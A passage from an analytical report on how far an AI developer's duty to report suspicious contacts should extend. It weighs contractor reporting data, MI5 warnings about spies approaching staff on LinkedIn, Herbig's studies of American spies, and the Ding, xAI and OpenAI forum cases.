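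The contractor figures have two opposing biases. They probably undercount approaches to people without access, because people with clearances must report suspicious contacts and many of their colleagues have no such duty. But they probably overstate the share of approaches that go through the hiring department, because résumés and emails, unlike conversations at a conference, leave a written record. This second bias makes an access-only duty appear to miss more approaches than it would.

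Contractors' reports also suggest how much work a duty to report suspicious contacts creates. According to the news site HSToday, DCSA received nearly 24,000 such reports in fiscal year 2021 and identified thousands of incidents that probably involved a foreign attempt to get secrets or compromise an employee. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the agency received at most 12 reports for each of these incidents. The assumed ratio in the two-tier example was much worse, at 113 harmless reports for each additional hostile one.

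There were also few reports. Cleared industry had more than a million cleared employees, so 24,000 reports is about one a year for every 40 employees. At that rate, the invented company would receive about 120 suspicious-contact reports a year from all its staff. However, contractors' security officers presumably discard many weak reports before sending the rest to the government, and an AI developer would have to do that sorting itself.

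### Approaches on networking sites

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said the agency had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. The University of Portsmouth quotes him as saying they targeted people "up and down the UK". According to BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*, the targets included staff in virtually every government department and in key industries. Many apparently engaged with the false profiles at first.

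According to the same article, once an employee accepts a spy's connection request, her colleagues become more willing to accept one too, because the spy seems to be a mutual acquaintance. A spy could therefore benefit from connecting with a company's event planner, even if the planner knows no secrets and never answers a message. This is some of the best evidence that approaches to people without access matter.

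Later warnings describe both broad and selective targeting. In November 2025, MI5 told British lawmakers that Chinese nationals working for China's Ministry of State Security were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale", partly to lay the groundwork for long-term relationships (AP, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) listed parliamentary staff and economists among the targets.

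In June 2026, the FBI, MI5 and the domestic intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that China's military intelligence services were targeting government and military personnel and "anyone with access to classified or privileged information", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* adds that the spies pursued journalists and academics who could have such access.

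These descriptions are compatible. Sending a message on a networking site takes almost no effort, so a spy can message many people and then pursue only those who reply and seem useful. Most first messages might go to people without access, while most serious recruitment attempts target people who have it or can lead to it. A count of first messages would then make an access-only duty look much worse than a count of serious attempts would. MI5's total is closer to a count of first messages, and it includes only detected approaches, which are probably the clumsier ones.

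A reporting duty that covers few employees may still expose a broad recruiting campaign. Suppose a false recruiter messages 100 randomly chosen employees of the invented company. About ten of them will have access, since 10 percent of the staff do. The table shows the chance that the security team receives no reports if each recipient with a duty to report decides independently whether to do so and nobody else reports.

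| Share of covered recipients who report | Chance of no report if only the ten with access must report | Chance of no report if all 100 must report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |

A wider duty makes a large difference if only 2 percent of the covered recipients report, but little if half do, because the company would then almost certainly learn of the campaign under either duty and could warn everyone. The low rates may be more realistic for a first message, since many of the people in the British cases engaged with the profiles. The true chance that nobody reports is also higher than the table shows, because employees' decisions are not independent, and a profile that convinces one of them will probably convince others.

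The calculation does not apply to a spy who contacts only a few carefully chosen people, like the fake headhunter who went through a recruiter and an assistant to reach a team leader.

### Spies without clearances

Histories of espionage cover people who went on to spy, not everyone a spy approached. The most detailed public data come from Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). It uses published sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, grouped by when they began.

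| Clearance when spying began | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 38 (56%) | 31 (42%) | 26 (39%) |
| Secret or Confidential | 13 (19%) | 19 (26%) | 11 (16%) |
| None | 12 (18%) | 21 (28%) | 29 (43%) |
| Unknown | 5 (7%) | 3 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

The rise from 18 to 43 percent in the share of spies without a clearance is much weaker evidence against an access-only duty than it seems, given who these people were and what they did. A rule for clearance holders would still miss all of them.

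Across all three periods, 62 people had no clearance when they began:

| How they got or offered information | People |
|---|---|
| Worked with an accomplice who had, or once had, access | 22 |
| Passed unclassified information, including export-restricted material | 21 |
| Remembered secrets from an earlier job, or had kept documents from one | 12 |
| Stole classified information | 5 |
| Falsely claimed to have access | 2 |

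Thirty-four of the 62 relied on access that they or an accomplice had at some point. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, worked in a bookstore and a bank while she helped her husband, a State Department analyst, spy for Cuba. He brought secrets home, and she transcribed them and passed papers to Cuban agents by exchanging shopping carts in a supermarket. A reporting duty for all State Department staff would not have covered her, because she didn't work there, and a duty only for staff with access would have covered her husband.

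The cases of the 12 people who relied on earlier access support reporting duties that last beyond a person's time in a compartment. After retiring from the Navy, the submariner Robert Hoffman wrote down secrets from memory and left them for people he thought were Russian agents but who worked for the FBI. Even a duty covering the whole workforce would have lapsed by then unless it continued after employment.

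A reporting duty for all staff would also have covered someone like Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a company that transcribed congressional testimony. Jeffries had no clearance, but his employer let him handle classified pages that he was supposed to destroy, and in 1985 he took some home and offered them to the Soviet Union. Nobody had recruited him, so he had no approach to report. His case supports restricting messengers' access to secrets more than it supports requiring them to report outside contacts.

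The increase since 1990 in the share of offenders without clearances also depends partly on what counts as espionage. Herbig's later data include more people who broke export laws, acted as unregistered agents of foreign governments or leaked to the press. In her list of names, 16 of the 29 recent offenders without clearances passed unclassified or export-restricted information, compared with one of the 21 from the 1980s. Without these people, the share would be about 27 percent for the 1980s and 25 percent for the period since 1990, so it would no longer show an increase.

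Herbig's previous study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), drew on files about 173 people. The Washington Times (2008) reported that nine of the 11 most recent spies in that study, who had begun since 2000, held clearances. Herbig also cautioned there that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

Most of an AI developer's secrets are unclassified, and its closest equivalent of a clearance is membership of a compartment. Someone who passes on a company's chip designs might count as a spy without a clearance in Herbig's data, even if the company considered the designs highly sensitive and restricted access to them. Her figures therefore probably overstate how often a spy would come from outside an AI company's own list of people with access.

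Offending rates also support concentrating on people with access. In the most recent group, 37 of the 67 offenders held clearances, although clearance holders are a small minority of American adults, so the risk per person was much higher among them. This is partly because people with secrets have more to sell, but that is also why a recruiter would choose them.

The data have the opposite bias for people who help a spy without knowing it. An assistant who tells someone posing as a conference organizer where her manager is staying has committed no crime and would not appear among the 209. Nor would an engineer who refused an offer and reported it. Herbig's figures show that few known spies were low-access employees of the organization they harmed, but spies may still have approached such employees often.

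### Volunteers and recruits

Contact reporting works best when an outsider makes the first move, and most known American spies made it themselves. Herbig could classify 207 of the 209 people:

| How spying began | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 (58%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 (28%) |
| Recruited by a friend | 5 | 9 | 8 | 22 (11%) |
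| Recruited by a family member | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (4%) |

Since 1990, foreign intelligence services have recruited 16 of 66 known spies, or about a quarter. Those 16 could have exposed their recruiters by reporting the first approach, if they had been willing. Spies who volunteered had no recruiter to report, which limits what any contact-reporting duty can achieve, however many people it covers.

The true share of spies who were recruited is probably higher than the data show. Volunteers often telephone or walk into foreign embassies, which the FBI watches, and some end up offering secrets to undercover agents. A foreign service can teach a recruit to avoid such mistakes. The data include only spies who were caught and whose cases became public, so they probably make contact reporting look less useful than it is.

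Reporting rules can miss recruitment by friends. In 1983, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, an American graduate student. The following year, Velazquez befriended Ana Montes, a student at the same university, and recruited her for Cuba. Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba in the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and damaged American intelligence over 17 years. A rule about foreign contacts would not have required anyone to report the friendship, because Velazquez was American. A reporting duty for all the agency's employees would have come too late, because Velazquez approached Montes before she joined. Screening that asked about earlier approaches might have revealed the recruitment, but only if Montes had answered honestly.

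Dishonesty also defeated the reporting requirement in the case of Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor with Top Secret access. In 2011, Bishop met a Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in Hawaii and began an affair with her. He later emailed her classified information in answer to questions about her research. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, but he hid the affair by changing her name on the forms to a masculine version. The requirement covered both Bishop and the relationship, but nobody discovered his lie in time.

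Both cases weaken the argument that extending relationship disclosure would catch many more spies, because people who have already decided to help the other side will probably hide their ties.

### Three cases at AI companies

Evidence from AI companies is more directly relevant, but there is much less of it. The table compares three well-known incidents: Linwei Ding's theft from Google, xAI's allegations against its former engineer Xuechen Li, and the 2023 intrusion into an internal OpenAI forum.

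| | Ding and Google | Li and xAI | OpenAI's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone take? | More than 2,000 pages about chips, networking and the software that runs Google's AI supercomputers | Trade secrets about the Grok chatbot, according to xAI | Details of AI designs from employees' discussions |
| Did the person hold weights or algorithmic secrets? | The stolen files were not weights, but some may count as algorithmic secrets | Probably algorithmic secrets, if the allegation is true | The hacker was an outsider, but the forum's users held some secrets |
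| Was there a reportable contact? | Yes, under a rule on outside jobs or foreign business ties | A rival's job offer, which most contact rules would not cover | None known |
| Would an access-only duty have covered it? | Only if the company counted computing infrastructure | It would probably have covered Li, but not the job offer | No |
| What does it say about contact reporting? | Something about where to draw the line | Little, since no foreign recruiter is known | Very little, since there was no recruiter |

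Three cases are too few to estimate how often spies approach people with access. They also overrepresent people who copy files, because downloads, unlike conversations, leave logs that investigators can use in court. Approaches through conversation may therefore be more common than these cases suggest. The missing cases could include spies getting secrets from researchers as well as useful gossip from receptionists, so this bias does not clearly favor either a reporting duty limited to staff with access or one that covers all staff.

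### Linwei Ding and the boundary of access

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from around May 2022 until April 2023. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. By early 2023, he was founding his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

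A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

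On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned his company, a Chinese start-up investor, and three entities related to the investor, all named in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

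The partial acquittal matters here because the case is often cited as an example of Chinese state espionage. In the remaining evidence, a start-up courted the engineer, who then tried to build his own business. He applied to a Shanghai government talent program himself. The case is therefore weak evidence of how intelligence services choose targets, but it is useful for testing which employees a reporting duty would cover.

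The files mostly concerned computing infrastructure, including the design of Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat computing power, data and algorithms as separate inputs to AI, and their study of algorithmic secrets covers only algorithms. Chip designs would mostly fall under computing power. But the software that coordinates training across the chips plausibly fits their definition of algorithmic secrets, which also includes design know-how that makes AI systems more efficient or easier to deploy.

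Whether Ding would have had to report the job talks depends on how a company drew the line:

| Duty | Would it have required Ding to report the job talks? |
|---|---|
| Access-only, for people who can reach weights | Not because of these files |
| Access-only, for weights and algorithmic secrets | Yes, if the company put the supercomputer software in a compartment and its rules covered foreign business ties |
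| SL5 Standard | Perhaps, if the company placed him at SenL-3 or above, where foreign contact reporting and limits on second jobs begin |
| Two-tier | The same as an access-only duty, unless the start-up asked for secrets |
| Whole-workforce disclosure of foreign business ties | Yes |

In the SL5 Standard's rule for assigning levels, "security-critical infrastructure" could mean the systems that keep a company secure, such as its login servers, or it could include the training cluster. A developer should settle this before it assigns levels. The simplest solution is to list chip designs and cluster software separately as sensitive assets, so nobody has to decide whether they are algorithms.

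A company should not use the legal definition of a trade secret to decide who must report outside contacts, because employees need to know on their first day in a job whether they have to report. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) describes how Ding's lawyer told the jury that the documents didn't meet that definition and that the case treated breaches of workplace rules as crimes. The jury disagreed, but only after an 11-day trial.

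If Ding's access is too limited to put him in the stricter tier, the two-tier duty works no better in his case than an access-only one. The duty on all staff covers only attempts to get secrets or access, and a job offer from a foreign start-up is not suspicious in itself. Covering him would require either a wider definition of access or a rule that all staff disclose outside business roles. The disclosure rule intrudes less than asking about partners and friends, and a company may want it anyway to prevent conflicts of interest.

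Any of these duties would still have relied on Ding's honesty. A report in June 2022 could have led Google to check his uploads about ten months before the uploads stopped. But he kept his ties to both companies secret, and someone copying files for a future business has an obvious reason not to tell his employer. Google's best chance might have been a report from somebody else, such as a colleague who heard about his presentations to investors.

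### Li, xAI and ordinary recruiters

In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

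She dismissed an amended version for good in June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not settle whether Li took anything.

The dispute between X.AI and OpenAI illustrates why employees may find a hostile recruiter hard to recognize, though it involves no foreign intelligence service and so reveals little about whom spies approach. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Lin describes questions about a candidate's past projects as a "routine" part of hiring. A spy posing as a headhunter can ask the same questions. An engineer who reported every recruiter who asked about her past work would mostly be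 reporting ordinary job offers, and would also be telling her employer that she might leave.

A developer could avoid this by asking staff to report a recruiter only for doing something a real recruiter would have no reason to do. Examples include refusing to name the employer after several conversations, paying for a written report on unreleased work, and asking the staff member to keep the contact secret from the developer. Staff with access could follow the same rule for job offers, so they would not have to reveal every interview.

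### The intrusion at OpenAI

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

No recruiter is known to have approached anyone in the incident, so a contact-reporting duty of any scope would probably have made no difference. The incident is more relevant to deciding who counts as having access. Everyone who could read the forum, whatever their job, could see design details worth stealing. If OpenAI had required only staff with access to secrets to report contacts at the time, an accurate list of those staff would have included every forum reader.
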